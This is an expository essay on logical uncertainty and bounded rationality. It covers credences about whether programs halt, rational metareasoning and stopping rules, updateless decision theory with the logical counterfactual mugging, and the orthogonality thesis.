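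Mercier and colleagues nevertheless consider these credences useless in practice. The agent does not know at any finite stage how close its current number is to the final one, or even whether it is too high or too low. In statistics, by contrast, methods that are right in the limit often have known rates of convergence. The comparison is fair, but it is a reason against relying on the limit, not against using any number before then. They suggest that a computable theory might require less than coherence, for instance only that B has probability 1 given A and "A implies B".

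### Learning that a program never halts

It seems reasonable that an agent that watches M run for longer should become more confident that M never halts, with its credence approaching 1 if that is true. At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable reasoner's credences approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence and meet some plausible coherence conditions, then some short true Π2 sentences have limiting credences as close to 0 as one likes. MIRI released their report, which summarises this result in its abstract, in December 2014.

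A self-referring sentence shows why. For a small number such as 0.01, Gödel's substitution method produces a sentence S that is true exactly if the reasoner's credence in S is below 0.01 at infinitely many stages. S is a Π2 sentence because it states that for every stage there is a later one at which the credence is below 0.01.

1. Suppose S is false. Then there is a stage m after which the credence in S is always at least 0.01.
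2. The statement that this holds at every stage after m is a true Π1 sentence, so the reasoner's credence in it approaches 1.
3. That statement implies that S is false, so the credence in S must approach 0. This contradicts step 1.
4. S is therefore true, and the credence in S is below 0.01 infinitely often. If it settles, it settles at 0.01 or less.

The conflict is worse if every credence must also settle on a final value and these values must be fully coherent. A program with a halting oracle could then calculate the final credences and go through the sentences as before, accepting either the sentence or its negation each time. It would list a complete, consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic and every true Π1 sentence. Rosser's argument also applies to programs with a halting oracle, so none of them can list such a theory. Therefore, no computable reasoner can meet all these demands.

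The easiest requirement to drop is near-certainty about every true Π1 sentence. Dropping it makes little difference to the lamp agent, since a credence that stays at 0.9 that M never halts keeps the lamp on just as well as a credence of 1. The theorem also does not show that reasoners will misjudge ordinary programs. The sentence S is about the reasoner's own credences, so it depends on the method that assigns them, just as the programs in Turing's and Rice's proofs depend on the supposed decider.

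### Good credences before the proof arrives

Coherence in the limit is also too weak for an agent that has to act. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an approximation could give a sentence any credence until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent P. Such a reasoner would have no useful credences about computations it has not run.

They wanted it to notice patterns first. Suppose a program f, given n, outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Without running f, a reasoner can see that "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" exclude each other, so its credences in them should not add up to more than 1. Their criterion, inductive coherence, concerns lists of sentences that a program can produce quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n. If the axioms prove that exactly one of the nth sentences in three such lists is true, the reasoner's credences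 in the three at stage n must add up to a total that approaches 1 as n grows. (Two further conditions concern contradictions and the convergence of credences.)

The criterion implies that if a fast program lists only theorems, the credence in the nth theorem at stage n approaches 1, even if the shortest proofs are far too long to find by then. Garrabrant and colleagues meet the criterion with a variant of Demski's lottery that draws random programs instead of single sentences. Each program outputs a list of sentences, and the lottery keeps the list if it is consistent with what it has already kept, so one draw can introduce a whole pattern. The method may take exponential time or longer to calculate a single credence. A stronger criterion, logical induction, followed the same year. It requires that traders in a betting market be unable to exploit the credences.

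The order in which a reasoner meets theorems can also distort its credences. Suppose it has credence 1/2 in an open statement A and 1/2 in an unrelated statement B, which is a theorem, though the reasoner has not recognised it as one. Someone then shows it a proof of "if A then B", which is true because B is. Conditioning removes the case in which A is true and B is false, which had probability 1/4, and the credence in A falls to 1/3. Two more theorems of the same kind reduce it to 1/5 and then 1/9. Proofs of statements that imply A raise it.

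*All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to show that someone choosing which theorems to prove can move a computable reasoner's credence arbitrarily far. It illustrates this with the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces that form two balls of the same size, and people who learn this may come to doubt the axiom. Sam Eisenstat later found a prior that resists such manipulation, presented in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior treats the random sequence in Demski's lottery as the order in which the reasoner learns true sentences. Any sentence not yet contradicted could come next, so the reasoner's credence in it never falls below the chance of drawing it in a single draw.

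### Whether uncertainty about a calculation is probability at all

One can object that none of these constructions quantifies probability, because nothing about a digit of π is random and there is no possible situation in which the digit is different. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, finds an early form of this worry in Gottlob Frege, who thought mathematics lacked the uniformity that makes induction reliable elsewhere. Even numbers that look alike each have their own properties, and they are not repeated trials of one experiment.

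Gödel was willing to speak of the probability of an unproven mathematical claim. His example was the claim that, for each n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. He said its probability approaches 1 as one checks it for larger and larger n. The logician George Boolos doubted that this made sense and wondered for which n the probability would pass 0.999.

The lack of randomness is the weaker part of the objection. A coin that has already landed under a cup is not random either, but people still bet on it at even odds. MacFie therefore defines a credence in a mathematical statement by the bets a person would accept, just as for a coin, and asks separately which credences are good. One can answer that with a scoring rule such as the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose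 a reasoner has to give a credence that each of many remote digits is a 7, and one in ten is. A credence of 0.1 every time scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09 on average. A credence of 0 scores 0.1, and a credence of one half scores 0.25. A reasoner who cannot calculate the digits therefore does best with a credence between 0 and 1, even though each digit is fixed.

Boolos's question is harder to answer, because scores of this kind only work across a class of questions. For a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the best credence is 1 or 0, whichever is right, and some program prints it. MacFie concludes that one can judge a method for assigning credences across a class, but not a single credence. Remote digits form an obvious class, but a famous conjecture could belong to several, such as conjectures that have survived a century of attempts or statements checked for all small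 numbers. The choice of class may change the credence a great deal, and MacFie accepts that this makes such credences partly subjective.

Independent statements raise a further difficulty, because a bet that pays only on a proof or a refutation never pays out on them. MacFie therefore excludes them and considers only decidable problems. The lamp agent does not need that restriction, because its score does not depend on a proof. But if M never halts and the agent's axioms cannot prove this, the agent never gets a final answer against which to check its credence about whether M halts. It can only rely on a method that has done well on questions with known answers.

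## When to compute further before acting: rational metareasoning, from the 1960s onward

An agent without a proof can run the program for longer or search for a proof before acting on its credence, and may choose better as a result. But computing uses time and electricity, and the delay may do harm. Metareasoning is the task of choosing which computations to carry out and when to stop and act. Even an agent with good credences needs a rule for this, because a logical inductor, for example, does not select which computations to run.

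### The value of a computation

According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), in 1967 Savage raised the problem of how to account for the time and effort of thinking, and in 1968 James Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed a way to do so. Matheson suggested valuing a computation as one values an experiment, by how much it should improve the decision. Good wanted chess programs to choose which lines of play to examine on the same basis. He later called the idea "type II" rationality and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian, 1995). Type I rationality, the ordinary kind, ignores those costs.

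From the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a formula that a program could use. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = E[max<sub>a</sub> U(a after c)] − max<sub>a</sub> U(a now) − cost(c).

Here U(a now) is the expected utility of act a given the agent's present credences, and U(a after c) is its expected utility once the agent knows the result of c. E is the average over the results the agent thinks possible. According to Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), the agent should therefore keep carrying out whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, then take the act that looks best.

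The formula simplifies by considering computations one at a time instead of in sequences. It also evaluates each as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald call this the single-step assumption in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989). The formula further assumes that the cost is a fixed amount the agent knows in advance, and that the agent already has credences about what the computation will show. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states the full definition, which assumes that the agent continues in the best possible way after c and subtracts the cost of all the computing this involves. This is more accurate, but the agent would have to plan every later step to calculate it.

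Russell and Wefald showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but it can still work well. Russell tested the rule in Othello against a standard program that searched six moves deep. The program using the rule won six of eight games and examined about one sixtieth as many positions. Eight games are weak evidence of which program played better, but the reduction in computation is large.

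### Two computations for the lamp agent

Suppose the lamp agent's credence that M never halts is 0.7, so turning the lamp on now is worth 7. For a cost of 1, it can first search for a proof, and the search settles the matter with probability q. Assume for now that q is the same whether or not M halts, so a failed search leaves the credence at 0.7. Searching first is then worth

10q + 7(1 − q) − 1 = 6 + 3q,

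which is more than 7 only if q exceeds 1/3.

The agent could instead give up 1 point to run M for longer, which can reveal only that M halts. Let r be the probability that M halts within that run. If it does, the agent turns the lamp off and scores 10 instead of 0. If it doesn't, the agent becomes more confident that M never halts and turns the lamp on, as it would have anyway. The expected gain is 10r, so running M is worthwhile only if r exceeds 0.1.

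Both calculations depend only on the chance of finding out that M halts, because nothing else would change what the agent does. The proof search has probability 0.3q of showing that M halts, so its expected gain is 10 × 0.3q = 3q. A proof that M never halts is worth nothing to this agent. An agent that leaned the other way, with the lamp off, would gain only from evidence that M never halts.

The agent also has to estimate q and r. For a proof search, this is much like estimating whether mathematicians will soon prove a conjecture.

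### Delay and unfinished proofs

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Eric Horvitz considered decisions in which the harm from delay depends on the situation. In his example, a computer in an intensive-care unit estimates the probability that a patient with breathing trouble has a certain condition, to decide on a costly treatment. The estimate becomes more precise with time, but every minute of delay makes it less useful to the patient. Horvitz multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount for delay, which a physician has specified in advance. The product rises and then falls, and the computer should act at the peak, even though its estimate is still improving.

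The best method of calculation can change too. Horvitz compares a random simulation with a simplified model that improves faster at first but more slowly later. The simulation is better while a patient is stable, but the simplified model is better if the patient suddenly deteriorates. His curves are illustrations, not hospital data, but they show why the right amount of thinking depends on the situation.

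In *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth* (1995), Horvitz and Adrian Klein applied the approach to mathematical proof. They studied a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from premises in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The program looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. Finding one shows that the conclusion does not follow, and ruling out every possibility shows that it does. A search that has ruled out a large share of the possibilities without finding a counterexample is therefore evidence that the conclusion follows.

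Let p be the credence at the start that the conclusion follows. Let s be the probability that the search would get this far without a counterexample if the conclusion did not follow. By Bayes' rule, the credence is now

p / (p + s(1 − p)).

Horvitz and Klein estimated these numbers from 750 randomly generated problems. No counterexample existed in 30% of them, so p was 0.3. In 20% of the rest, the program had still found no counterexample after 40% of the search. The credence that none exists is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 0.68. When the program first sorted the problem so that counterexamples tended to appear earlier, the 20% fell to 8% and the credence rose to 0.84. An agent whose lamp had to match the answer would begin with the lamp off and turn it on long before the program finished.

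The method depends on knowing how much of the search remains. The program can calculate this in propositional logic because there are finitely many possibilities. Horvitz and Klein note that the calculation becomes difficult in first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists", because the space of possibilities can keep growing while the program searches it. Similarly, after running M for a billion steps, the lamp agent cannot tell what fraction of the work is done.

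### When the search may never end

So far, q has been the same whether or not M halts. But q must depend on whether M halts if the agent's axioms may leave the question open, because they can do so only when M never halts, and then no search will settle it. The agent cannot always avoid such questions, because a program that could tell, for every M, whether sound axioms settle the question would solve the halting problem. With such a program, an agent could search for the answer when the axioms settle the question and say "never halts" when they don't.

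Suppose an hour of searching lowers an agent's utility by 1 and combines running M with looking for a proof. If there is an answer to find, each hour of searching finds it with probability one half. Two agents both have credence 0.3 that M halts. The first is sure that its axioms settle the question. The second has credence 0.5 that M never halts and a proof of this exists, and credence 0.2 that its axioms do not settle the question.

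| Hours without an answer | Sure the axioms settle it: credence that M halts | Gain from another hour | Unsure: credence that M halts | Credence in independence | Gain from another hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The gain from another hour of search is ten times the chance that the hour reveals that M halts. This chance stays the same for the first agent, so it should search until it finds an answer, which takes two hours on average. The second agent should stop after two hours and turn the lamp on, because a third hour would lose more than it gains, and each later hour would gain even less.

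If the second agent insisted on an answer, it would search forever with probability 0.2, and its expected loss would be infinite. Hay and colleagues prove that if each computation subtracts a fixed amount from the score, the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. Perfect information would raise the lamp agent's expected score from 7 to 10, so if each hour of searching subtracts 1, the best policy searches for at most three hours on average and eventually stops with probability 1.

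There may still be no fixed limit on how long an agent computes before acting. In one of their examples, an agent must choose between an act that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and it can simulate the second act repeatedly before choosing. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the agent should continue until the numbers of successes and failures differ by two. Results that keep alternating can delay this for any length of time, though long delays are very unlikely.

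After two hours of fruitless search, the lamp agent's credence that M never halts has risen from 0.7 to about 0.81, partly because independence would mean that M never halts. If the goal depended instead on whether M halts on every input, independence would be compatible with either answer. The agent would still have a reason to stop searching, because the chance of finding an answer would fall, but the failed search would be weaker evidence about which act to choose.

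### Why looking one step ahead stops too early

The single-step assumption can lead an agent to stop computing too early. Suppose the agent's credence that M never halts is 0.4, so turning the lamp off now is worth 6. The agent can run M for up to two hours. Each hour reduces its payoff by 0.5, and M has a 0.2 chance of halting in each hour.

Running M for only one hour doesn't raise the agent's expected score. If M halts, the lamp stays off. If it doesn't, the credence that M never halts rises to 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, which makes the two switch positions equally good. After two hours without halting, the credence is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the agent should turn the lamp on. With both hours available, its expected score is 8 before the deduction for computing time. The expected deduction is 0.9, because the agent needs the second hour only if M has not halted in the first. The plan's net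 expected score is therefore 7.1, but an agent that looks only one hour ahead doesn't run M at all and has an expected score of 6.

Hay and colleagues explain that the one-step rule can stop too early because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. They prove that whenever the rule recommends computing, the best policy computes too. A recommendation to stop is not enough by itself. Stopping is justified if the rule would also stop in every situation the agent could reach by computing further, as in the table above after two hours.

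They also propose a better approximation, the "blinkered" policy, which plans any number of computations ahead but only about one act at a time. In simulated choices among 25 acts, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which soon reached a point where no single computation could change the choice. They tested a related rule in Go on a small board. This rule estimates the value of many further simulations at once, and it won 64% of games against a standard method when each program could simulate 10,000 games per move.

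### The difficulty of choosing computations

Metareasoning takes a lot of computation when it plans further ahead. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), show how hard it can be even in simple settings. In one example, a newspaper company has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. If it has five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, but if it has six, it should spend them all on the third, so knowing the best plan for five hours doesn't help it plan for six.

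They prove that this allocation problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. Nobody knows a method that solves all such problems quickly. Choosing which of several possible acts to evaluate next is at least as hard. So is choosing a sequence of tests to identify the state of the world, which is PSPACE-hard in general.

These results concern the worst case. The newspaper problem becomes easy if every extra hour in a city saves less than the one before, although Conitzer and Sandholm note that real algorithms often make no progress at first. An agent can still use an approximate rule if the rule saves more computation than it uses, so the results are no reason to abandon metareasoning, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not intend them as one.

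*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) studies a class of planning problems in which an agent can compute the best allocation of its thinking time in polynomial time. But this computation still takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem, so the agent has to decide how much time to spend on metareasoning, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on.

### The regress and Lipman's answer

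This regress seems to threaten the idea of type II rationality. If an agent chooses its acts imperfectly because thinking takes time and effort, it is odd to assume that it chooses its methods of thinking perfectly. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the problem with an agent that can take either $100 or a prize worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can test whether the number is prime, but it may not know how long its calculator will take, or whether looking for a better algorithm would be worthwhile.

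Lipman builds a series of larger and larger sets of options. The first contains only the acts. Each later set adds procedures for investigating the agent's uncertainty about the options in the set before, and these procedures bring new uncertainty. Even all the finite stages together may be incomplete, because a procedure that performs one computation from each stage in turn belongs to none of them. So Lipman continues the series through the infinite ordinals. He proves that the sets eventually stop growing if there is a limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty one computation can address. The agent's options then include every way of thinking about its options, and Lipman assumes that the agent chooses the option that seems best to it.

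This removes the charge of inconsistency. The economist who builds the model, rather than the agent, goes through the infinite series. Lipman also allows for procedures that never stop, since no algorithm can recognise all of them. But the agent's view of its options may be badly mistaken, and the theorem does not show how long it should think. Philosophers still study the regress, as in Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022).

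### Fixed and learned stopping rules

In practice, an agent can end the regress by following a rule that it does not reconsider each time. Horvitz noted in 1987 that designers would have to use experience or rules of thumb to limit the effort spent on metareasoning. Russell and Subramanian develop this idea into a different standard of rationality, bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine over the range of situations it will face. They argue that full type II rationality is seldom useful, because choosing the best computations for a decision is often harder than making the decision.

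The designer must then find a good program, but can do so before the agent has to act. This may still be difficult, but the effort is spread over all the agent's later decisions. For the lamp agent, the rule could be as simple as "search for two hours, then act on your credence". The rule will sometimes stop the search just before a proof would have appeared, and a bounded-optimal agent can accept this if any rule that avoided it would do worse overall.

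An agent can also learn by trial and error when to stop computing. *Learning to select computations* describes metareasoning as a decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. The agent incurs a penalty for each computation and receives a reward when it stops and decides. A learning algorithm can use these penalties and rewards to improve the stopping rule.

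Researchers have begun to apply the same reasoning to language models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose a developer gives a model 10 points for each correct answer and deducts 1 point for every thousand words of reasoning. This training favours another thousand words only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The model does not need to calculate this chance when it receives a question, because training has already shaped how long it tends to reason.

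A learned rule of this kind depends on the training questions. If the model could answer all of them with enough work, a long failed search during training is never a sign that a question is independent of the axioms. The model may then learn to behave like the agent that was sure its axioms settle the question, and keep searching when it would do better to stop.

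## What it can mean to want a fixed mathematical fact to be so: the debate from 2009 onward

The lamp agent has a reason to compute because it can still move the switch afterwards. Suppose instead there is no lamp, and the agent scores 10 if M never halts and 0 if M halts, regardless of what the agent does. The agent then wants a mathematical statement to be true for its own sake.

### Why the goal seems hollow

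The argument that no act can serve this goal is short:

1. M's text is fixed, so whether M halts does not depend on which act the agent chooses.
2. The score depends only on whether M halts.
3. Therefore every available act leads to the same score.

The agent does not know whether that score is 10 or 0, but this does not affect its choice, because every act has the same expected score, 10p, where p is the agent's credence that M never halts.

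Running M is no better for the agent than any other act. Suppose the agent's credence p that M never halts is 0.7, so its expected score is 7, and a day's run has a 0.1 chance of showing that M halts. If the run shows this, the expected score drops to 0. Otherwise the agent's credence rises to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78, and its expected score rises to about 7.8. The average over the two results is still 7, so the run gains nothing and uses time and computing power. The agent therefore has no reason even to find out whether its goal is satisfied. It also can't raise p by deciding to write out a proof that M never halts, because it can only decide to try, and it will fail if no proof exists.

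Step 1 is wrong if M's behaviour depends on the agent's choice. Suppose M runs the agent's own decision program on a certain input and halts exactly if the output is "off". M's text is fixed and whether it halts is a mathematical fact, but the agent settles that fact by choosing. Wei Dai built a decision theory on this idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The agent works out what would follow mathematically if its program gave one output rather than another. It may have preferences about all of mathematics, but it can "optimize" only the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. *Ambient Decision Theory* describes a variant in which an agent controls which mathematical structure a fixed definition specifies.

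The argument holds for Goldbach's conjecture and for most of the facts that people hope for, because they do not depend on anyone's decisions in this way.

### What such a want could consist in

People seem to want things that no act could affect. In *The Value Question in Metaphysics*, the philosopher Guy Kahane discusses people who hope that God exists or fear that they lack free will. He argues that these attitudes presuppose that one possibility would be better than the other. Yet many philosophers hold that if God exists, God exists necessarily, and a true mathematical conjecture is also necessarily true. There are several accounts of what a person wants in such cases.

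Perhaps the agent only wants its actions to match the fact. It would then be the lamp agent, which has a different goal, one it can act on. If M halts, the lamp agent can still score 10 by turning the lamp off, while the agent that wants M never to halt scores 0.

This account is nevertheless often right about people, whose wants can be more specific than their words. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting What You Want*, give the example of Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that spoiled milk would satisfy. They reject the principle that anyone who wants p has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the possible worlds where p is true. The principle also has the odd consequence that, if Goldbach's conjecture is true, wanting it to be true is the same as wanting 1 + 1 to be 2, since both are true in every possible world. A mathematician's want may be as specific as Millie's and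 require, for instance, a proof that she understands. She can act on that want by looking for a proof.

Philosophers call a distinction hyperintensional if it separates statements that are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Ignoring such distinctions causes problems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats logical omniscience as an early example. A theory that describes desires only by possible worlds has a similar problem, because it cannot distinguish one mathematical hope from another.

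Another account compares worlds, including impossible ones. *A Puzzle About Desire* considers the view that desiring something means preferring how things would go if it held to how they would go if it did not, and calls it promising but not yet precise enough. For a mathematical fact, one side of the comparison is impossible. A conditional that starts from an impossibility, such as "if 7 were even, 8 would be odd", is called a counterpossible. On the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, every counterpossible is true because no possible world makes its first part true. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Then "if it were false, number theory would be duller" and "if it were false, number theory would be livelier" are both true, so the comparison fails. To avoid this, some philosophers add impossible worlds, in which contradictions or false mathematical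 statements hold.

Almeida, in *On Discovering God in the Pluriverse*, describes a comparison that needs no impossible worlds. We can ask whether it would be better to learn that the world includes a God or that it does not, since for all anyone knows for certain, we could discover either. Similarly, the agent may prefer learning that M never halts to learning that it does.

Both comparisons explain what the agent wants, but neither gives it a reason to choose one act over another. In every world where M never halts, the agent scores 10 whatever it does, and in every other world it scores 0. Giving weight to impossible worlds may change p, the probability that M never halts, but every act still has an expected score of 10p. Preferring one discovery to another also gives the agent no reason to act if nothing it does affects whether M halts.

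The want may instead be a favourable attitude that guides no action. *Reasoning About Want* reviews work by some linguists who hold that "A wants P" presupposes that A believes P to be possible. Because this requires only the belief, someone who has not seen a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture can want it to be true even if it is false, and therefore impossible. A favourable attitude of this kind seems the best description of the pure case. Such a person may feel relief at a proof and disappointment at a counterexample, though nothing they did could have helped satisfy the want. The attitude does not function as a goal, and if a desire is by definition a tendency to bring something about, it is not a desire either.

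### The logical coin

Impossible worlds could still matter to a choice if something real depended on what the agent would do in them. Vladimir Nesov proposed a case that seems to have this feature. It adapts Nesov's earlier thought experiment, *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which a perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

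In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, posted in September 2009, Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π, with even standing for tails and odd for heads. The digit is a logical coin, a mathematical fact that serves as a coin toss because nobody involved knows it yet. Before anyone calculates the digit, the agent's two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Digit is even (credence 1/2) | Digit is odd (credence 1/2) | Expected gain |
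|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy if the credence in "odd" is above 1/101. But the digit is 8, and once the agent knows this, paying costs $100 and appears to gain the agent nothing.

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's article on Wei Dai's theory, the two most common decision theories are inconsistent about the original coin. Agents following causal decision theory judge an act by its effects, and those following evidential decision theory judge it by what it is evidence of. Both would agree to Omega's request beforehand but refuse when Omega asks. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that looks best from its prior credences and follows it whatever it observes.

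To explain why this agent pays, Wei Dai writes the situation as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure twice, after tails to determine whether the agent hands over $100 and after heads to determine Omega's prediction. Because both calls run the same procedure, the output "pay" loses $100 after tails and gains $10,000 after heads. An ordinary agent that sees tails drops the heads case from its calculation, but an updateless agent keeps it at its original weight of one half.

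*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for extending this to the digits of π. Suppose an AI cannot yet calculate the millionth digit and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face Omega, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the successor should pay if asked, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that bets on digits at all will accept, so it will write a successor that pays even after calculating that the digit is even.

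If an agent should never wish to replace itself with one that chooses differently, it has to choose as that successor would. It must keep choosing by its original credences about mathematics, and pay even when the digit has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this conclusion "pretty startling".

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes a case in which an agent is asked to give up much more. An agent that wants only paperclips learns that the millionth digit of π is odd. Omega has therefore given it control of a universe that can produce either 10<sup>10</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>20</sup> staples. If the digit had been even, an agent that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips or 10<sup>10</sup> staples. The staples agent now asks for control, since before they knew the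 digit, both would have agreed that whichever of them got control would hand it to the other. At that point, the paperclip agent would have expected half of 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips with the agreement and half of 10<sup>10</sup> without it. But if it gives up its universe now, the only paperclips it gains are in a world where the digit is even.

### Whether the digit might have been otherwise

Nesov wanted to undermine the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth could not. On Nesov's account, Omega finds the part of the agent's program that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces it with the opposite answer, and runs the edited program. Running it involves no contradiction, because it is ordinary code.

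In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked what would happen if the question were whether 0 is odd, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 0 were odd, or if a digit of π were different, because the answer depends on how Omega edits the program. For a large enough reward, an agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite itself so that the method produced the right answer. Any decision procedure that had to cover all problems of this kind would therefore sometimes give its user reason to replace it. Nesov thought the two cases differed only in degree. The edit is much harder to make for 0 because the knowledge that 0 is even affects so much of an agent's reasoning, while knowledge of a remote digit enters it at one place.

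Some versions do have an objective answer. Omega can ask what the agent would do if told that the digit was even, and find out by running the agent's program on that message. In Nesov's version, Wei Dai also found a reason to pay that does not require π to be different. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may really be even, or the agent may be the edited copy that Omega is running to make its prediction. If it is the copy, paying earns $10,000 for the original. Both possibilities are consistent with mathematics, and the agent cannot tell which is true.

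*Doubts about Updatelessness* goes further and concludes that "counterlogicals don't exist", meaning that there is no fact about how things would be if mathematics were different. It compares two agents that know the digit is odd and follow the same policy, but differ in the details of how they calculate the digit. Each is willing to pay as long as it thinks the digit is odd, since Omega would then never ask. Omega edits a copy of each program to see what the agent would do if the digit were even. The edit misses the first agent's way of calculating the digit, so its copy still thinks the digit is odd and is willing to pay, and the agent gets the reward. The edit changes the second agent's calculation, so its copy refuses to pay and the agent gets nothing.

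The post therefore treats the problem as unfair, and as a question of influencing Omega's computation rather than caring about impossible worlds. This account is convincing for the mugging, where a real predictor hands out real money, but it offers the paperclip agent no reason to give up its universe, because nothing there will reward it for doing so.

The same post shows that an agent should learn some facts before it settles on a policy. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if the bit were 0. The agent can first look at another bit, which matches the hidden one 75% of the time. Agreeing to pay without looking is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50. Looking first, and agreeing only if the visible bit is 1, is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1) = $0.625. This works only if Omega leaves the visible bit unchanged when it simulates the agent.

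Abram Demski raises a different worry in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). If Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same digit, an updateless agent keeps paying forever. Demski expects many readers to feel eventually that the money is going to a world that was never real. One remedy is to require that the agent eventually take into account each fact it has learned. Demski does not fully endorse this rule, but argues that without something like it, an agent with a broad prior may never learn, because far-fetched worlds in the prior can keep determining its choices.

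The obvious reply is that an agent that expects to take the digit into account later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it never does. Demski answered that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule either. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later sketched basic results on when agents following several versions of the theory keep their properties over time.

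Whichever side is right, the plain wish about M still gives an agent no reason to choose one option over another. Even an updateless agent, which compares policies instead of single acts, values every policy at 10p if its score depends only on whether M halts.

### The orthogonality thesis

Goals of this kind also bear on the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. One of his examples is an AI whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of π indefinitely. That goal is purely mathematical, and any agent with a computer can act on it.

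Bostrom allows for some weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complex goals, and an agent may need to integrate a goal with its decision processes to count as having it.

Stuart Armstrong accepts that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and defends a narrower version in *General purpose intelligence*. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. That statement changes as the agent becomes more intelligent. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals that are too complex to use. An agent that needed five years each time it checked its goal, for example, could not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable timescale.

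Yudkowsky states the limit in terms of tractability. In the strong form, pursuing a goal for its own sake adds no difficulty to finding acts that achieve it. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens offering a vast reward for achieving the goal. An agent that simply wants the result can do at least as well as a person could for the reward. The table applies this test to several goals, including two of Yudkowsky's examples, the hash goal and one about apples.

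| Goal | Does any act serve it better than another? | Could someone find such an act for a reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate more and more digits of π | Yes | Yes |
| Make the lamp match whether M halts | Yes | Yes, by relying on a credence |
| Make a hash of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible | Presumably | No |
| Make the number of apples on a table both even and odd | No | No |
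| Have the fixed program M never halt | No | No |

The thesis can still apply to a goal that nobody can check. The lamp agent may never confirm that it has succeeded, but it can choose a position for the lamp intelligently. Armstrong therefore excludes more goals than he needs to when he rules out those that take too long to check, at least if checking means establishing for certain whether the goal is satisfied. Checking matters more for one of Armstrong's suggested methods for building such agents, in which one part of an AI measures progress towards the goal and punishes the rest for failure. That part would need something it could measure, such as the agent's credence that the lamp is right.

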